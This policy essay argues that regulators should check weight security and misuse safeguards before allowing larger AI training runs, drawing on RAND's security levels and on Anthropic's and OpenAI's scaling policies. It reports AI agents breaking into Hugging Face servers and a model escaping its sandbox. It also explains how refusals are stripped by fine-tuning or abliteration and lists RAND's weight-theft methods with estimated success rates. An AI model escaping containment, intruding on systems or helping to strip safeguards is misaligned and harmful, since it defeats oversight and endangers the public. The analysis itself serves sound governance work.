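# Weight security and misuse safeguards as conditions for moving to more training compute

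## Why protections are checked before more compute is allowed

A compute gate is a point at which a regulator decides whether a developer may train an artificial intelligence model with more computing power than before. Such gates would matter after a halt on training frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Governments would first agree to stop training runs above a certain size, and later raise that limit in steps. Before each step, a developer would have to satisfy the regulator on several requirements, including that thieves could not steal the next model and that users could not use it to cause serious harm.

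There is no international halt on increases in training compute, and no international check on protections before increases can resume. The closest existing practice is the policies that developers write for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025, and that most risk management in the field is still voluntary.

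The regulator would limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Limiting dangerous abilities would be more direct, but Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Developers plan the size of a training run in advance. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and thinks a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030. If the regulator raised the limit tenfold at a time, moving from the first level to the second would require four approvals. Compute is still only a rough stand-in for dangerous abilities, and Belfield concedes that his proposals lose much of their motivation if algorithms improve significantly. A developer could then build a more dangerous model without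 asking for more compute.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

A thief would want the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model and alter it. RAND (2024), a research organisation whose study of weight security sets out five levels of protection, singles out the weights because they are the product of costly compute, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid these costs and pay only to run the model, which RAND estimates cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief would also need the architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the weights themselves.

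Security controls protect weights and training systems from theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Misuse safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. For example, developers train the model to refuse such requests, screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, monitor accounts, and vet customers who want the riskier functions. Containment limits what the model itself can reach or affect while its developer trains and tests it. Capability thresholds are stated levels of dangerous ability at which these protections must become stronger. A developer might, for instance, require stricter security controls once a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

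### A stolen copy cannot be recalled

Security is checked before a run starts because the weights could be stolen well before the model is ready. Developers save copies of the weights throughout a run so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. Each copy, or checkpoint, is a complete model that can be run. Belfield notes that the most capable systems take months to train, so for a good part of that time the developer has something close to the finished model, quite possibly before anyone has tested it thoroughly. A thief with enough hardware could also continue training an unfinished checkpoint.

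Strictly, protection has to be in place only before a training run produces something more dangerous than what is already in circulation. The earliest checkpoints of even a huge run are less capable than models anyone can download, so a thief would gain very little by stealing one. But nobody can reliably say when a run will pass that point, because model abilities are hard to predict, which is why compute was counted in the first place. Checking security before the run starts keeps a developer from discovering halfway through that its security is too weak, when it would have to either stop an expensive run or continue exposed.

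Theft of the weights is so serious because the thief can escape the safeguards. Classifiers, account monitoring and vetting run on the developer's servers, so they are not copied with the weights. The model's refusals are copied, because many safeguards, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, are in the weights themselves. But a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples the thief chooses. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that researchers had found no safety training robust to cheap fine-tuning methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The same paper points out that a defence inside the weights would have to withstand every fine-tuning method anyone later invents, because the thief keeps the copy and can wait. This would remain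 true even if safety training has improved since 2024.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and the safety constraints on these models can already be removed. The CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes one method, called "abliteration". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless".

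Misuse through the developer's own service is much easier to correct than misuse of a stolen copy of the model. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Access through a stolen login can also be revoked. Google's incident responders, cited in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), saw criminals hijack companies' access to language models and run up charges that reached $1 million at some companies before the access was revoked. A government can also withdraw a whole model, as the US administration did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but such an order could not reach a stolen copy. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's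 office warns that sudden suspensions may also push customers towards Chinese models.

The contrast is one of degree, though. A banned user keeps any dangerous instructions they have already obtained, and some of a hosted model's abilities can be copied through its answers. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) that US agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The rival needs its own compute and ends up with an imitation. Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation, but limits and monitoring on the service might.

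### Three deadlines

Security controls must be in place before training. Belfield proposes that developers first notify the government of a planned run, then submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, including details of their information security, and eventually wait for approval, as they would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic's early policy also made security a condition of training. To train and store a model at its third safety level (ASL-3), the company had to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal the weights.

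Before internal use, a developer needs containment, limits on which staff can do what with the model, and a record of what they do. Employees start working with a new model well before the public does, which exposes the weights to more people and machines, and the model can cause harm from inside the company. This deadline is easy to overlook because no customers are involved yet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, models that act on their own through computers, broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system drove from end to end. *What Also Happened*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that OpenAI's most advanced model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, on 20 September, and that OpenAI paused the model.

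Staff can misuse a model too. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he had also used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, as The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The charge is unproven, and the tool may have done no more than a good search engine would. But the case shows why some misuse safeguards need to be in place before a model is launched.

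The full set of misuse safeguards must be in place before release, when outsiders first get access to the model. Developers can hardly finish them sooner, because they train refusals into a particular model and tune classifiers to its capabilities. At the training gate, a regulator can therefore inspect working security controls but only a plan for the misuse safeguards, perhaps with evidence of how earlier ones performed. For this reason, Belfield would add a release gate, where regulators review independent tests and can require more testing, safeguards or training before they authorise deployment.

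Publishing a model's weights is as irreversible as having them stolen. RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. There are real arguments for publishing. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote that open weights help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate its own break-in after the guardrails on closed models blocked the work. A regulator might well accept those arguments for a given model, but it would have to decide before release, on the assumption that somebody will remove the model's refusals.

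### Thefts so far

Few cases of leaked or stolen model weights are publicly known. RAND wrote in 2024 that one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both statements can be true because weights can leak without a break-in.

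The situation at frontier developers looked much the same later in 2026. Alper wrote for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights were known but there were many reports of distillation. The article covered letters in which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally. Intruders at Hugging Face reached internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

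The closest thing to a new case is Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses and was breached twice in October 2026. In the first breach, attackers used internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and for a limited number of these the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as Claims Journal reported in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks linked that breach to a criminal group, which Greig describes as financially motivated. In the second, on 24 October, an intruder came in through an outside cloud provider, reached development machines and ran an unauthorised workload on them. Greig says the intruder reached datasets and "other AI-related data". The Russian business outlet Инк says that Fireworks itself named model weights, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff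 binnen Wochen*, also lists weights among the affected data.

So attackers appear to have accessed weights through a supplier, though it is less clear whether they took usable copies. Fireworks' business is giving developers access to open models, so any they took were probably customers' adapted versions of models whose originals anyone can download. By mid-November 2026, it seems nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model from the company that trained it.

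Thefts of model weights can easily go unreported. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a victim that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. People close to the subject seem to doubt that the defences are good. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even the third of RAND's five security levels. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told Congress that the United States could not safeguard its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, in *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*. This is his opinion rather than a test result, but Senator Banks's office (2026) considered the question open enough to ask AI companies in April whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights.

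Five people familiar with OpenAI told reporters that employees had warned for years that its controls were so lax that foreign governments could get sensitive technical information with relative ease. OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security, and a person familiar with its recent change of strategy said that an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, blames competition, writing that leaders in the field "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, that pressure is a reason to require security before training, because a developer that isn't allowed to train until its security is ready gains nothing by delaying the work.

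## Writing a rule that makes training wait

Anyone drafting such a rule must decide what triggers it, which activity it delays, whether a developer that falls short must stop or has only missed a target, and when the developer may proceed anyway. Two companies have publicly answered these questions, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised eight times since 2023, and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. Both documents are voluntary and each company can rewrite its own, but they are useful drafts because people have had to work under them.

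### What brings the duty into force

The first version of Anthropic's policy (2023) used test results to sort models into safety levels. A model reached the third level (ASL-3) if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic counted any capability that someone could get out of the model with extra work costing less than 1% of what the model cost to train. It gave no credit for refusals, because fine-tuning could almost certainly remove them for less than that. A regulator deciding how well a developer must protect its weights should do the same.

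A model can cross a threshold between two tests, so Anthropic set its tests to give an early warning. The warning was meant to come while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra calculations.) Anthropic then repeated the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that narrowly avoids the warning in one test will have almost four times the warning point's effective compute by the next. Because the threshold is at six times, effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 while staff finish testing.

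A tenfold compute step would break this arrangement. If a regulator found the current model just short of the warning point and approved a run ten times larger, the new model could use up the whole sixfold margin before its training ended, even with no improvement in methods. The regulator would need tests partway through the run or a much wider margin, and margins are hard to establish. Anthropic (2026) reports that after a year under its policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques. It dropped the figure in October 2024. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

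A more basic difficulty with a compute gate is that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The regulator has to rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities or on the planned compute alone.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026 and seems to be the newest, the company can cross its threshold for automated research if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and if the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' gains in one year. If more compute and better methods each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the rate it is 81-fold.

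In November Anthropic relied on the word "expects" to declare the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November to the US securities regulator, in which the company based this declaration on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It had not seen this in its current models. A day earlier, in the technical report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

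So a developer can declare a threshold met before it has a model that meets it, as a compute gate requires. But people can argue about a forecast for a long time. Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July, for example, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research while other causes slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level.

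Planned compute leaves much less to argue about, because a developer knows the size of a run before it starts. But as Belfield concedes, better methods can produce a more dangerous model within the same limit. Anthropic avoided this problem in 2023 by defining "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements as well as compute. A regulator could combine the two approaches. The duty would apply automatically to every run above the compute limit, and the regulator, rather than the developer, would decide whether to extend it to a smaller run if tests or forecasts suggested that the run would cross a capability threshold.

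### What has to wait

Anthropic's 2023 policy could delay the start of training or interrupt a run. If a model triggered the ASL-3 tests mid-run, training had to pause until the security measures were ready. Anthropic also applied the security requirement to storing the weights. In a compute gate, this would keep the requirement in force for as long as the developer kept the weights. If a regulator checked security only when a run began, it could not hold the developer to the requirement afterwards.

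OpenAI makes release wait at one level of capability and further development wait at a higher one. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model with "High" capability requires security controls that meet a matching standard, and OpenAI may not release it until its misuse safeguards are also adequate. At "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security controls. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

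The Critical clause is the closer model for a compute gate because it stops development, not just release. Its weakness is that, read literally, it lets development resume once OpenAI has written down a standard that OpenAI itself considers adequate. The framework separately requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so a document alone would not be enough to resume. Still, a regulator would want the halt to last until someone outside the company had confirmed that the controls were working.

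OpenAI has promised to rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the plan on 18 August, along with new monitoring that adds about 20% to the company's compute costs. No new version seems to have appeared by the end of November, so Version 2, including its Critical clause, is probably still in force. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges the company's protections by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

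Delaying a model's release does little to prevent theft of its weights, because the weights already exist by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. In its announcements of 30 November 2026, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company delayed pretraining "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks to tighten safety*. He described highly restricted computing clusters to make the company's model designs harder to steal. Anthropic had moved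 dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more.

A rule that makes training wait for weight security should define "training" carefully. Developers now do a good deal of their training after pretraining, much of it by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the rule covered only pretraining, a developer could finish that stage just under the compute limit and carry on with the rest. The limit should apply to all the compute that goes into a model, including the compute used to train any earlier model it was built from.

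### A stop or a goal

A rule that makes training wait might read, "A developer shall not begin or continue a run above the limit until the regulator has confirmed in writing that the required security controls are operating." A rule that only sets a goal might read, "A developer shall aim to have these controls by 1 July and shall publish its progress." If the controls are late, the first rule blocks the run, while the second only requires the developer to report the delay.

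In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay new models or both whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

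But in that same version, of 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The standard already didn't require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", employees working for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

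Anthropic gave reasons for the change. At ASL-3, it feared that large numbers of people would get weapons help from an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. In its view, the few employees who could steal the weights added little to that risk. For its research threshold, it saw sabotage by the AI system itself as the main danger, and theft as barely relevant. This is a reasonable argument about amateurs with weapons, but it would not carry over to a compute gate meant to keep a frontier model from a rival state, because one employee stealing one copy would be enough. Whatever the merits of these reasons, a standard does little to constrain a developer that can redefine it shortly before having to meet it. A regulator should control the definition, and should not relax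 it for a training run that is already waiting.

Version 3.0, announced in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), dropped the general stop. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what the company recommends for the whole industry, as does version 3.4. The industry recommendations, which Anthropic declines to commit to unilaterally, include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. For models that could automate research, Anthropic itself plans "moonshot" security research, meaning ambitious projects that may fail, and comprehensive logs of its internal AI development.

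Anthropic's security and safety plans are now set out as goals in a public Roadmap, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. It had "moderate confidence" of managing this by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The goal seems to have been a good one, with a date and a real comparison, but no training run would have had to wait if the work had failed.

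*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Under the 2023 text, the board had to approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The old stop was therefore a promise that the company could withdraw in public, with some damage to its reputation, and it eventually did.

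Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, after it had given up its general promise to stop. Version 3.1 had stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. The delay shows that a company with only goals can still hold back a training run. But Anthropic chose the date and it alone will judge whether the work is good enough, so nobody outside the company can know in advance whether it will delay the next run too.

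### When the developer may go ahead anyway

The 2023 policy had an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case public as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic said in a footnote that it would measure the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, so a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

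OpenAI took the opposite course in 2025 with a marginal-risk clause, a provision that lets a developer lower its protections when a competitor runs similar risks with weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements on three conditions:

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
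- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition prevents the worst outcome, in which two companies take turns weakening their protections to undercut each other. If each has to stay better protected than the other, only the one with stronger protections can use the clause. But the condition still ties OpenAI's protections to those of its most careless competitor, and protections that are better than that competitor's may still be weak. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the overall risk has risen.

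Anthropic now also allows marginal-risk arguments, subject to procedural requirements. If it thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by what others are doing, it must compare its models and protections with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. These requirements are useful, but they set no minimum level of protection.

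The marginal-risk argument has some merit when applied to theft. If two companies have equally capable models and one guards its weights poorly, a thief will target that company, and expensive security at the other achieves little. The argument is much weaker at a compute gate. A developer asking to exceed the limit hopes to build a model better than any in existence, so there would be no equally dangerous model to steal elsewhere. If several developers apply at once, each could point to the others' future models, but the regulator can hold them all to the same standard. A rule for compute gates therefore does not need a marginal-risk clause for comparisons among the developers it binds.

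Anthropic's appendix on competitors also contains commitments that work in the other direction. They concern "highly capable" models, which cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have a highly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their protections or delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but will not necessarily wait.

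The appendix therefore requires a delay only where Anthropic is far ahead or everyone else is careful. It requires none in the ordinary case, where several companies are close together and their protections vary in quality. Amodei wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the condition about a clear lead is hard to meet. The appendix probably did not require Anthropic to delay its training run, even though the company had declared three weeks earlier that its research threshold was met.

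### Can one developer stop alone?

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which each party would be better off if all held back but none gains by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to improve its protections and the others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. The world could then be less safe than if that developer had continued.

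The argument depends on a prediction about a situation that Anthropic writes "has not yet arisen", but thinks likely enough to prepare for. It also depends on the belief that a careful company at the frontier makes everyone else safer, which is hard to test and convenient for the company. Amodei (2026) offers some evidence for this belief in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own firm's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would also work for a company that was publicly delaying a training run.

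Fear of losing the race to less scrupulous rivals is a weaker reason not to wait for weight security than for other protections, because those rivals could steal the new model. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but a state that can copy the weights gets the model without building it. Delaying training by a few months to secure the weights might therefore preserve more of a lead than it gives up. This doesn't hold if a competitor is about to train a comparable model with poor security, since the state would steal that one instead.

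In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, cautiously agrees with Anthropic that it is better for a company to admit constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI welcomes the Roadmap and the new risk reports because they make Anthropic more transparent, and hopes that others will copy them. But it notes that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements. GovAI thinks that whether the change does good on balance depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how competitors react.

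Having to stop training also gives a developer a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold. If the declaration would delay training by months, the people interpreting the tests know this, and the tests usually leave room for interpretation. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its research thresholds. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. There is no evidence that it distorted the result, and crossing that threshold would have required only a written case about the risk of misaligned models, which is much less burdensome than a pause. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. A regulator could likewise apply the stricter protections whenever a developer can't rule out that it has crossed a threshold,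 so that uncertain results no longer favour the developer.

Removing the stop does not settle the matter, however. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined non-public company data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy no longer contained a general stop by then, so fear of one can hardly explain the difference between the two assessments. Such thresholds are hard to judge, and a company preparing to sell shares may have other reasons for choosing its words. METR published its review on 5 November and Anthropic made its declaration on 10 November, but nothing shows that the review led to the declaration.

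A rule that bound all developers would answer much of the collective-action argument. A developer that had to wait would know that nobody else could train above the limit with weaker protections. A competitor could go first only if its security was ready sooner, which would give developers an incentive to do the work early. They would also be less tempted not to declare a threshold, because planned compute would trigger the duty and the regulator would judge the protections. In its recommendations, Anthropic also expects that developers under a credible common regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights, and that the required level of security would depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside that regime.

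A national rule would solve only part of the problem, because it would not bind foreign developers. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese ones. A single six-week delay fits within that lead, but a wait of a year or more for much stronger security might not. Even an international rule would have to deal with secret training runs and countries that had not joined. The 2023 emergency exception seems suited to those cases, because it requires an exceptional danger, consultation with governments and a public explanation. A regulator should decide whether to grant it, since a developer can always find a competitor who looks reckless.

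Stopping may also hurt a developer less than the argument assumes. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced its six-week delay. One day's trading proves very little, and investors may have been responding to something else, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

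### What the law requires

No law in force seems to require a developer to get its security approved before it starts training. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must name the attackers that their security is meant to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and keep their controls in place throughout the model's life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them.

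Signatories also promise to proceed with development, release or use only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, which on paper can make training wait. But each provider makes this determination by its own criteria and does not need permission to begin. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, which gives a provider some ground to dispute whether European officials could stop a training run. The Code has its own narrow marginal-risk clause, which exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That exemption is sensible, but it would rarely help a developer at a compute gate.

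California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, and a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

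If a developer committed in its SB 53 framework to stop training under certain conditions, California could punish it for continuing. That gives developers a reason to leave the commitment out. Anthropic addresses the statute's requirements in a separate document, so the state would not automatically enforce its Responsible Scaling Policy. A law that enforces voluntary commitments needs to be paired with a minimum standard, because otherwise developers can reduce their risk of punishment by promising less.

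In his November essay Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to WPXI, he would slow development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve correspondingly. This is close to the stop that his company gave up in February, but the two positions are consistent under the collective-action argument because the law would also bind his competitors. To protect the weights in time, the proposal would have to be changed to cover models that a developer *expects* to reach the threshold, or any run above a set amount of compute.

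## What each weight-security level demands and how long it takes to build

A law that makes training conditional on security has to state how much security is enough. The usual reference is the five-level scale RAND published in 2024, which defines each security level, from SL1 to SL5, by the attackers it should probably stop. A regulator can therefore begin by asking who might try to steal the weights. RAND offers its lists of controls as a starting point for security teams and warns that they are not a complete standard, so a regulator would have to develop them into one.

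### Who might steal the weights, and how

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They identified 38 ways of getting at model weights and sorted them into nine categories. Many are familiar from other crimes, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or exploiting a flaw in software that the company hasn't updated. Others are more typical of intelligence services, such as training an agent to get a job at the company, tampering with its equipment before delivery, or picking up the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. The list also includes a military takeover of the data centre. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, usually against other kinds of organisation.

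RAND sorts attackers into five classes (OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity") by the staff, time and money behind a single operation. The classes still seem to be in use, since *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND study, reprinted them unchanged. The table pairs each class with its security level. Every level includes the controls of the levels below it.

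| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Resources for one operation | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, access limited to what each job needs |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, encryption in transit, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
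| SL3 | OC3: criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests of employees, four independent layers |
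| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

An attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, but only tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. SL4 should therefore stop most of a leading state's operations, but it may well fail if that state makes one developer's model a top priority. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can "likely" thwart most attacks of the relevant kind, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

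The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, and RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* reports these estimates as rough averages. The experts assumed that the target was an ordinary technology company with basic security. For methods aimed at a particular defence, they assumed that the company had that defence. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed further steps to get them.

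The experts estimated that an amateur has a 40–60% chance of tricking an employee into giving up useful access, and a criminal group more than 80%. They put the chance of placing an agent in a job at most at 20% for a criminal group, 40–60% for a standard state operation and over 80% for a top-priority one. They also gave a top-priority operation a 60–80% chance of getting into a network with no outside connection. Such a network is a central defence at SL5, so these estimates help explain why RAND wants seven other layers as well.

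RAND generally placed a defence against a given method at the lowest level whose attackers it estimated to have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with that method. A level may therefore leave out defences against methods that rarely work, which is reasonable for a single attempt but less so for many. If a method succeeds 10% of the time and attackers make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Regulators should consider how many attackers a model will attract as well as how capable they are.

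The estimates have probably become too optimistic. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make poorly resourced attackers more capable. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, wrote the essay to propose a national security programme, but good evidence supports the prediction. Thiergart reported in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a later model, Astra, at its highest level of cyber capability. A criminal group with $1 million can presumably do more now than RAND's experts assumed, so a developer might need some SL4 controls just to stop OC3 attackers.

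RAND's analysis mostly concerns theft by foreign states, but RAND notes that weights are much harder to protect if the developer's own government is willing to use force or legal power against the developer. This matters for an international agreement because a participating state could secretly take the weights from a company on its own territory, and no level of company security can be expected to prevent that.

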